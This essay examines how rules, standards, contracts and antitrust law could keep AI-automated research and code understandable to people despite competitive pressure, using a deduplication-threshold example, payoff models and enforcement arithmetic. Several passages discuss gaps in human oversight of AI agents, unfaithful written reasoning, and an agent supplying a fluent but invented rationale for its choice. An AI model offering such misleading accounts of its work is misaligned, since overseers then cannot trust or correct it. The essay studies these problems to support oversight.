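# Rules and agreements that keep AI systems understandable to people under competition

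## Why human legibility costs money and why rivals drop it

AI systems now write much of the software used to build new AI systems, and they run a growing part of the research. A company can let that work move faster than its staff can follow, or it can pay to keep the work understandable. Various rules and agreements push companies to pay: technical standards, duties to document and log, conditions in government contracts, requirements that a named person sign for a system, and developers' promises about their own research. But under any of them, keeping the work understandable takes time and money now, the benefits come later and go partly to other people, and a competitor that stops doing this ships sooner.

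Human legibility is the degree to which competent people can understand how a system works and why its makers built it that way, well enough to predict, correct and change it. The legibility tax is the time, money or performance a firm gives up to keep its systems legible. A legibility mandate is a binding rule or contract term that requires a firm to keep some aspect of its systems legible.

### A record is not yet understanding

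Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has an AI agent work on its training pipeline. The pipeline is the series of programs that collects text, filters it and feeds it to a model in training. The agent rewrites the stage that removes duplicate documents. The old code dropped only exact copies. The new code scores pairs of documents for similarity and drops one of the pair when the score passes 0.83. The stage now removes far more junk, training finishes sooner, and every test passes.

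The company gets a record of all this automatically. Its version-control software stores the old and new lines, and the agent's transcript runs to hundreds of pages. But a competent engineer still might not be able to learn from that record why the threshold is 0.83. The explanation may be on page 212 of the transcript, where nobody has read it. Or the agent may have tried forty values and kept the one with the best benchmark score, in which case there is no further reason to find.

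Suppose the next model is weak in Welsh because Welsh web pages share so much template text that the new code treats them as copies. An engineer who understands this stage would suspect the similarity threshold within an hour, while a company that has only the record would have to read through it to look for the cause.

Rules tend to blur these states because some take much more work to check than others, which makes it tempting to require a log and assume the rest. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a log exists. To find out whether a competent stranger could understand the change from the log, the inspector has to give it to one and see how they do. Checking whether somebody at the company does understand the change means questioning that person, and the answer holds only until they change jobs or the agent rewrites the stage again.

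Software teams make a similar distinction in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes two purposes of review, finding faults and building a shared understanding of the code across the team. Their team makes Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. A machine reviewer can do much of the fault-finding, but it cannot take over the second purpose in the same way, because the people on the team have to understand the code themselves.

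InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is not unusual, since few large programs have ever had one person who understood all of them. Human legibility requires that someone be able to understand each part when it breaks, without requiring one person to understand the whole program.

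### Where the tax falls

The most visible cost is paying people to read. Wang and co-authors put the number of changes merged daily into Anthropic's main code repository at about 2,500 in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September. If a person spent 15 minutes on each change, reading them all would take about 80 full-time people at the May rate and more than 900 at the September rate.

The Claude Code team, which keeps its code in a separate repository, has responded by limiting human review. AI agents check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws, then a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team says it aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo).

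The team's results have been good so far. Between June and September, the volume of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that needed reverting fell by more than 40%. Some of the human reading that firms have dropped was probably of little value. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that when Anthropic launched a commercial version of its automated reviewer in March 2026, at $15 to $25 per review, customers were telling the company that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Inside Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once the tool read every change.

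But reverts and incidents measure only faults that show up fairly quickly. Neither number would change if the duplicates stage ran smoothly but nobody could explain it, and the trouble with Welsh would take longer than one summer to appear.

Human review also delays work, and the delay matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. If an engineer spends eight hours writing the new stage and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it, skipping the review cuts the job from ten hours to eight. If an agent writes the stage in half an hour, skipping the same review cuts the job from two and a half hours to half an hour, making it five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a result from 1960s computer design: the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole.

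*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, applies the law to AI developers and concludes that each step of automation makes it more expensive to keep people in the remaining steps. It cites an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Some of that time is surely people taking breaks, but the delay still gives managers a clear reason to require less human input.

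The tax also includes lost performance, which isn't measured in hours. The developer could insist on a duplicates stage that a person can reason about, perhaps a short list of explicit rules, and accept that more junk gets through and the model comes out slightly worse. It is hard to say how much performance a firm gives up this way, and the loss may shrink. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own automation, counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was roughly as good as human code by then.

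Readable code doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.83. An agent can write a rationale in seconds, but it is expensive for an engineer to check whether the rationale is true, for instance by rerunning the stage with other thresholds on computers that could have been training models.

That kind of checking needs people who still know how removing duplicates goes wrong. They keep that knowledge by doing some of the work themselves, more slowly than an agent would. The extra time is probably the easiest cost to cut, because no one notices the lost knowledge until something fails. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

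### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to describe what a firm loses when it stops paying. Their subject is automated AI research: research and development work on AI that AI systems carry out, from writing code to choosing experiments. In their definition, an actor has oversight of this work to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for example by reviewing what AI systems produce for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve this. It includes the expertise to understand the research as well as the staff time and monitoring tools to control it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. The gap is a subtraction:

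oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity, which matters when designing a legibility mandate because a developer can have capacity it does not use. It may employ three engineers who could understand the new duplicates stage but never give any of them an afternoon to study it. Chan and colleagues list financial cost and negligence among the reasons firms leave capacity unused. They examine only what raises or lowers demand for oversight. They do not specify how much is enough, because people weigh safety against cost and research speed differently. A regulator who wanted to order firms to close the gap would therefore have to set that level.

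Automation could widen the gap between the oversight firms achieve and the oversight they need. Oversight may weaken because results become harder to follow (Chan and colleagues mention novel mathematics), companies keep fewer human researchers, and those who stay lose the hands-on knowledge of their systems that lets them spot errors. Faster progress also leads to rushed decisions. At the same time, the need for oversight grows because agents produce more code and run more experiments per day, and they may make more mistakes than people do. Their work may also feed into higher-stakes decisions, since the next model could be a bigger jump than the last.

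Automation could also make oversight easier. Agents leave logs and intermediate reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight and speed up the development of oversight tools, and more capable systems could make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues compare the shift to the adoption of higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in machine-level code and still have it do roughly what they intended.

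The analogy is good within limits. But most of the reasons for optimism concern capacity, which narrows the gap only if a firm chooses to use it, while volume grows whether or not the firm makes that choice. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could spend the freed-up time on making models more capable.

### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, all self-reported. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Some coverage was confused by a higher figure of over 90%. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains that this was the leadership's estimate for all code, including scripts and experiments that never reach the main codebase. Pistillo and colleagues, citing Anthropic's announcements, report that the merged share had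 also passed 90% by November. Share of code is a crude measure, and Anthropic itself warns that counting lines puts quantity over quality.

The figure for research is more directly relevant to understanding. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct course and approve the output. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. People therefore still supervise all of this work, at least formally, but Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies.

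### The trap as the firms describe it

Outside experts and the companies' own staff explain why this continues in much the same way. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from frontier developers, academics and officials. They expect heavily automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them. They also expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even developers that dislike the effects.

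A year later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with a similar diagnosis. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they describe every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They do not ask for a pause now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

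The signatories are much less united on the remedy. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, says the idea works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects more reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

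The statement is about speed, and legibility is relevant only as one of the things speed endangers. The signatures also don't show how strong the pressure is. Still, senior people at rival firms describe restraint as something none of them can sustain alone, which matters because a rule binding all of them could then change what each gains by cutting corners. A developer that holds back its new duplicates stage until an engineer understands it falls days behind a rival that doesn't, and customers comparing the two finished models would struggle to tell which firm had waited.

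### Enforceable and verifiable

Whether a rule can take away the rival's advantage depends on whether it is enforceable and verifiable. A rule is enforceable if an identified body can impose a penalty or loss on a firm that breaks it. It is verifiable if someone other than the firm can establish from evidence whether the firm follows it.

A rule can be verifiable or enforceable without being both. A law that requires a developer to keep its agents' logs is enforceable and mostly verifiable if a regulator can demand to see the logs and fine the company when they are missing. A law that requires the developer to employ someone who understands each change to the training pipeline can carry the same fine, but it is harder to verify, because the regulator has to find out what an engineer knows, and a form with the engineer's name on it does not show that. A developer might also volunteer to let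 outsiders question its engineers about the duplicates stage and publish the results. Anyone could then see whether it kept its word, but nobody would have the power to act if the engineers did not know why the threshold was 0.83.

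## How a shared rule changes what a firm gains by cutting legibility

Two developers, A and B, sell competing models. While both keep their systems legible, each earns a profit of 10% of revenue. A firm that cuts legibility no longer bears the legibility tax, and its profit rises by 2 points. Its rival's profit falls by 3 points, partly because customers move to the firm that ships sooner and partly because buyers grow warier of all AI products when one that nobody can explain goes wrong. The numbers are only illustrative. A's profit comes first in each cell:

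| | B keeps legibility | B cuts legibility |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps legibility** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A cuts legibility** | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

If B keeps legibility, A earns 12 by cutting it and 10 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 9 by cutting and 7 by keeping. So A earns 2 more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms cut and earn 9, although each would have earned 10 if neither had cut.

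*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a similar table for AI companies' spending on safety in general. It finds that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same, or if the payoffs change in favor of cooperating, for instance because exploiting a cautious rival earns less. With the numbers above, A gains 2 points by cutting legibility even if it is certain that B will keep its systems legible. Trust alone therefore gives A no reason to cooperate, and a rule has to change the payoffs.

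The table also doesn't show when gains and losses arrive. In a race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves forward by 1 step each round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't, and it earns more in every round by choosing the unsafe option. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that, at the end of the race, the company loses everything it has earned. Similarly, a firm that cuts legibility saves days on the duplicates stage before the trouble with Welsh appears.

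### When a rule holds

Let c be the legibility tax that a firm saves by breaking the rule for a year, p the chance that someone catches and penalizes it in that year, F the fine, and L the sales it loses on being caught, with c, F and L all as shares of annual revenue. A firm that cares only about money complies when

c ≤ p(F + L)

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same condition to India's data protection law. In their example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and reputational damage adds 1 billion. A firm with a 15% chance of incurring both losses if it doesn't comply expects to lose 525 million, so it complies, as it would at any chance above 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

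That conclusion depends on a fine 25 times the cost of complying. Cutting legibility could be much harder to deter. Suppose the tax is 2% of revenue and the fine is 3%, the EU AI Act's ceiling for many breaches. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.3% of revenue, so a firm gains 1.7% of revenue by cutting legibility. The fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection reached 67%. If being caught also cost the firm 5% of its sales, a 25% chance would be enough.

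With a 30% chance of detection, the fine and lost sales lower the expected payoff from cutting legibility by 2.4 points. In the payoff table, if B keeps legibility, A now earns 9.6 by cutting and 10 by keeping it. If B cuts, A earns 6.6 by cutting and 7 by keeping. A therefore does better by keeping legibility whatever B does. The rule has to bind B as well, because otherwise B could cut while A kept legibility, leaving A with 7 and B with 12. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and buyers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

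A legislature could also raise the fine. At 10% detection, F and L would have to total 20% of revenue to deter a firm from saving a 2% tax. But Darapaneni and colleagues warn that severe penalties combined with uncertainty make firms avoid things the regulator would have allowed. That seems a real danger here, because nobody has settled how well an engineer must understand a system to satisfy a legibility mandate.

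The alternative is to catch more firms. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of finding any given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The three-year figure shouldn't be compared with the 67% bar, because a firm that goes undetected can save the tax for up to three years. In any one year, a 32% chance of a 3% fine costs the firm 0.96% of revenue on average, less than half of what it saves.

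Even the 80% is optimistic for legibility. If the agent has written a fluent but invented rationale for the 0.83 threshold, an auditor who only reads the file may have a 10% chance of noticing. That would lower detection to 4% per audit, and a longer file wouldn't help. The auditor would do better to ask an engineer what would happen at a threshold of 0.9 and then test the answer.

The instruments in use or under discussion act on different terms of the condition:

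| Instrument | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Industry standards | Lower c through shared formats and tools; raise p if they give auditors a clear test |
| Documentation and logging duties | Raise p by leaving evidence; add F where a regulator can fine |
| Purchasing conditions | Raise L, because a seller that breaks them can lose the contract |
| Sign-off by a named person | Adds a personal penalty to F |
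| Tests of human understanding | Raise p for firms with good files and staff who can't explain the system |
| Developers' promises | Add L if customers or staff care about a broken promise; leave F at zero unless someone can enforce the promise |

The regulator rarely knows c. Researchers have tried to measure one part of it, the monitorability tax, which is what a firm gives up by using a model with readable reasoning instead of a cheaper or stronger one that is harder to read. But a firm knows far more than the regulator about its own delays and lost performance, and has a reason to exaggerate them while the regulator is setting the fine.

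### The same rule costs a small firm more

If documenting a system costs any firm €400,000, that is 4% of revenue for a firm with €10 million a year and 0.004% for a firm with €10 billion. If the fine is 3% of revenue and offenders lose no sales, the large firm complies as long as the regulator catches at least one offender in 750. The small firm saves money by breaking the rule even if it is certain to be fined, because its fine would be only €300,000. Only a further loss, such as an order to withdraw the product, would change its decision.

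The €400,000 is a disputed estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, gave it as the most a typical small or mid-sized firm would pay for a high-risk system, meaning one used for a purpose, such as hiring or credit, that the Act lists for its strictest product duties. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose study supplied the underlying numbers, replied that this was too high. It had estimated the cost of a new quality management system (set procedures for controlling how a firm designs and tests its products) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Only firms without such a system pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that European Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment because most companies making AI systems already had one.

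The top of the CEPS range plus a year's upkeep comes to about €401,000, so Mueller's figure is best read as a newcomer's first-year cost at the top of that range. Upkeep alone would cost the €10 million firm about 0.7% of revenue, and a 24% chance of a 3% fine would then be enough to make it comply. Other parts of the legibility tax grow with a firm's activity. A developer whose agents make ten times as many changes has roughly ten times as much to read, so large firms don't escape that work.

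Privacy law offers some evidence that the burden is uneven in practice. Darapaneni and colleagues review studies of the EU's data protection regulation, one of which found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits. They consider the overall cost modest, but say it fell on small firms and that the resulting concentration benefited large ones.

Exempting small firms is the simplest way to spare them the fixed cost of a shared rule, but exempt firms could still gain an edge over each other by cutting legibility, and any firm near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it. Larger competitors that must still comply may also lose sales to exempt firms. Shared tools avoid these problems because they lower the fixed cost without excusing anyone from the rule. The EU has partly taken this approach. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* lists simplified documentation templates, free supervised test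 environments and lower assessment fees for smaller companies, which must still meet the core requirements.

Duties can also increase with a firm's size. Indian law reserves its heaviest data protection duties for processors that the government designates as significant, and Darapaneni and colleagues favor this design. They also expect that, if firms copy successful peers, enforcing against the most visible firms first would spread compliance fastest. But revenue is a poor basis for setting legibility duties. A start-up with few customers and thousands of research agents may need more oversight than a large company that sells a simple scoring tool.

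### A model of restraint without fines

Firms might also hold back without the threat of a fine, if they fear the result of racing enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-maximizing firms would do so. Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays the same or rises as the leader moves further ahead. Development has no direct cost. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

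The result depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level at the threshold can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
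- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

There are two cutoffs because a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows too. When both firms slow, each gives up its own growth but avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth, so the loss per unit of capability is α − β. A firm that slows while its rival races loses the full α. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs, so both firms would earn more by pacing together, but a leader that slows down when its rival never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

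Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy it. With g at one half and a six-month lag, a firm that secretly races builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk that never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is below a critical length. At high risk, pacing can survive any lag, although mutual racing remains possible. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, could shorten or remove the lag.

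Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection does not always help in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Firms may then no longer stop early until detection becomes fast enough to make early stopping work again.

The result on pace applies only partly to legibility. It fits the part of the legibility tax that comes from delay, since a firm that waits for its engineers to understand a system gives up capability much as a pacing firm does. But the safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rises without any effort from firms, whereas legibility takes effort. In that paper, two firms with equal capability also create equal risk, even if only one of them understands its system. And most failures of an unexplained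 system would hurt one firm and its users without ending the whole industry's profits.

The lag is where I'd expect the largest difference, and it makes legibility the harder case.

When a firm releases a model, anyone can test how capable it is, but the release doesn't reveal how legible it is. If the firm has cut legibility, its rivals may not find out until something breaks and the firm can't repair it. To discover the cut sooner, an embedded evaluator would have to question the engineers as well as track how capable the firm's internal models are.

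*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a choice closer to the one legibility involves, with firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms in a large enough market race even when reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Commitment devices and limits on resources improve the outcome in some environments but not all.

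### When legibility repays part of its cost

The payoff table assumes that a firm always gains by being the only one to cut legibility. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this for the race to build superintelligence. It argues that if the shared risk is high enough, a developer prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable. In the post's model, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of disaster.

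With the same change to the table above, A would earn, say, 9.5 if it alone cut legibility, and the other numbers would stay the same. A would then keep its systems legible if it were confident that B would too. Fines would matter less, and outside checks would matter mainly for reassuring each firm about the other. This may describe automated research at the frontier, where developers say they fear a shared disaster. It fits ordinary products less well, because a firm may welcome the failure of a rival's product.

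Legibility can also pay for itself in more ordinary ways. The engineer who suspects the similarity threshold within an hour saves the company a long search, and customers may pay for legibility too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes firms that build products on another company's AI model and bear costs when that model is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider recovers some of its safety spending through higher fees. In the paper's analysis, audits and fines raise safety investment further but reduce profits, and this result assumes perfect enforcement.

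The condition should therefore use the net tax. If a firm spends 2% of revenue on legibility and gets 1.5% back, c is only 0.5%. A 3% fine then deters the firm if the chance of detection is 17%, instead of 67%. If 5% of sales is also at stake, a chance of about 6% is enough. If the firm gets back the full 2%, it needs no rule. Askell and colleagues add that the pressure to cut depends on an advantage to being first, and that this advantage may not exist because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

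A firm recovers the cost of legibility less reliably from customers than from savings on repairs, since customers can rarely tell which firm has paid for it. The savings on repairs go straight to the firm, but they take time to arrive. If an agent rewrites the stage every month, the firm has to pay to understand it again, often before the earlier understanding has helped to fix anything.

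## Industry standards and agreements between competitors

Customers could reward firms that keep their AI systems understandable if they could tell which firms do. A technical standard, a published document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, can help by giving auditors a text to check a firm against. Companies write most standards themselves, so they can start without waiting for a legislature, but rivals that agree on costly rules can face challenges under competition law.

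### How a standard gains force

A standard usually binds nobody when it first appears, but it can become binding later. The National Electrical Code, an American standard for wiring buildings, is one example. Committees of manufacturers, installers, inspectors and others draft it, and a private association publishes it. According to the US Supreme Court in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), many state and local governments adopted the code into law with little or no change, testing laboratories normally refused to certify products that did not meet it, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that departed from it.

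A legibility standard could take the same route. Suppose a committee of AI developers agrees that every change an agent makes to a training pipeline must come with a reason that an engineer has tested. When the standard is first published, a firm loses nothing by ignoring it. If several firms adopt it, toolmakers build the format into their software and complying gets cheaper. Auditors then start to certify firms against it. Failing an audit costs a firm money once a bank that buys AI systems requires the certificate in its contracts, or an insurer refuses to cover firms without one. A legislature can go further by ordering firms to follow the standard, or by treating compliance as meeting a legal duty.

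The committee's wording of a standard limits what anyone can enforce later. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its 1980 meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. Developers could shape a legibility standard in their own interest without packing a meeting. Those with staff to spare for committee work would also bear the cost of complying, so they have a reason to settle on records their agents already produce.

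### What the existing standards test

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the main standard that AI companies can already get a certificate for. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, assignment of roles, risk assessments and way of finding and correcting faults. An annex lists controls, including technical documentation and event logs, but a company may omit a control if it justifies doing so. An outside auditor normally issues a certificate for three years and returns each year to check.

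All of this tests a process. The clause on competence comes nearest to testing understanding. It requires people whose work affects the company's AI to have suitable education, training or experience, and the company to keep evidence of this. An auditor can check that from CVs and training records, so an engineer with a doctorate in machine learning would pass without knowing why the similarity threshold in the duplicates stage is 0.83.

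The European standards have more legal effect. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the EU AI Act, and their joint committee JTC 21 is drafting them. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a firm following it meets the legal duties it covers. A firm can still comply in another way, but it then has to show that its approach meets those duties, so most firms will probably follow the standard.

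JTC 21's work includes standards on quality management, logging, transparency and human oversight. The quality management standard concerns procedures, the logging work concerns whether a system records the right events, and the transparency work concerns what a provider tells the organizations that use its system. Human oversight comes closer to testing understanding, because the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits. But those people usually work for the organization using the system, and they could oversee it well without knowing why its makers built it as they did. For most high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it can claim the presumption of conformity before any outsider has examined the system.

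The draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, before the others. CEN and CENELEC set a target of having the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, about a year before the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) contains the clearest statement of the goal of keeping AI systems understandable, though it has no legal force. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write it. Its companion report on AI agents lists legibility as one of ten principles and distinguishes it from auditability. An agent is auditable if someone can reconstruct what it did, and legible if people can understand its planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning.

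They advise developers to build interfaces that explain these things to a reviewer, instead of listing actions in an opaque log. They describe one format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains summaries of the agent's plan, along with the inputs and outputs of its tools and signs of whether it followed policy. For the duplicates stage, a good packet might show an engineer on one page that the agent tried forty thresholds and kept the one that scored best.

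Even so, the principle tests the explanation, which the engineer may never read. The explanation may also be wrong. Anthropic research cited in the companion report found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning behind its answer. The principle also covers how an agent decides, but not whether anyone can follow its code a year after it was written. Casper and Mindermann call legibility one of the best-established requirements in frontier AI governance. That seems overstated, because the rules they cite concern explanations of a system and its decisions, and none requires a firm's engineers to understand what its agents have built.

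The consensus appeared in July 2026 and describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one, so nobody can certify a firm against it. Standards committees could still borrow from it. It points to OpenTelemetry, a project that is defining common conventions for recording what any company's agents do.

### A standards body for frontier models

Frontier developers already discuss norms on readable reasoning through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a separate American organization to test the most capable models before release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the industry would fund the organization, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up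 to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers. But FINRA's power comes from the state. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, a government commission approves FINRA's rules, and a broker that FINRA expels can't keep dealing with the public. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan has no such legal backing. A developer that ignored a bad result would risk its reputation and perhaps some customers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that would have, from the start, the legal power to block unsafe models.

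On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support". By the end of the month, the planned body had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, but it does not appear to have launched by the end of November.

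The tests he proposed would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deceptive or risky behavior by agents. A model could pass them all even if nobody at the company could explain the pipeline that produced it. The proposal doesn't include a legibility test, but testers with 30 days would have time to interview some engineers for one.

A failed test would also need consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testing can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix what testers find. Otherwise, she warned, testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

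Smaller developers object to who takes part in these agreements. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. "Cartel" has a legal meaning, and the charge can apply even when the firms mean well.

### Why an agreement can look like collusion

In the earlier payoff table, both firms are better off if they agree to keep their AI systems legible. But a competition authority would see two rivals that agreed to release products later and then made higher profits.

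In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an American engineering society defended a rule in its code of ethics on safety grounds. The rule barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and endanger the public, which is close to the argument for a shared legibility rule. The Supreme Court rejected the defense without deciding whether the society was right about safety. It held that judges can weigh how an agreement affects competition, but only Congress can excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

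The case is a difficult precedent for AI developers, but the society had suppressed bargaining over price, which is central to competition. A rule about records leaves developers free to compete on price and model performance.

The European Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions shows that an agreement about technology alone can also be illegal. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and reached a common understanding of how much fluid a car would use. Each then knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so existed. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, and Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. But the Commission did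 not object to other parts of the cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and joint work on dosing software.

Developers could therefore probably agree on a common format for recording why an agent chose a threshold, much as the carmakers could share a filler neck. They would face legal trouble if they also agreed that no developer would explain its pipeline more fully than the format requires, because none of them could then win customers by making its system easier to understand.

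An agreement to keep a new duplicates stage out of use until an engineer understands it is harder to classify, because it improves the product but also delays it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that agreements among AI developers to slow down can count as restrictions on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. This agreement is narrower than a general slowdown, but it has some of the same effect, especially if it applies to thousands of changes a day.

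### The lawful routes

Open standard-setting is the most established way for rivals to agree on technical rules. A 2004 US statute protects standards bodies that are open and balanced, decide by consensus and allow appeals. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standard-setting against the harm rather than condemn it outright. If a body has notified the authorities, antitrust plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it, instead of the usual three times that amount. The proposed standards authority might qualify if it gave firms like Cohere a real voice, but the statute does not protect participating companies, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still be liable for what they agreed there.

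The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach. A standards agreement normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard and outsiders can access it on fair terms. Separate guidance on sustainability agreements adds that participants must be free to go beyond the agreed level, which the carmakers in effect were not. The sustainability rules don't obviously cover legibility, but a committee could adopt that condition anyway to avoid legal trouble.

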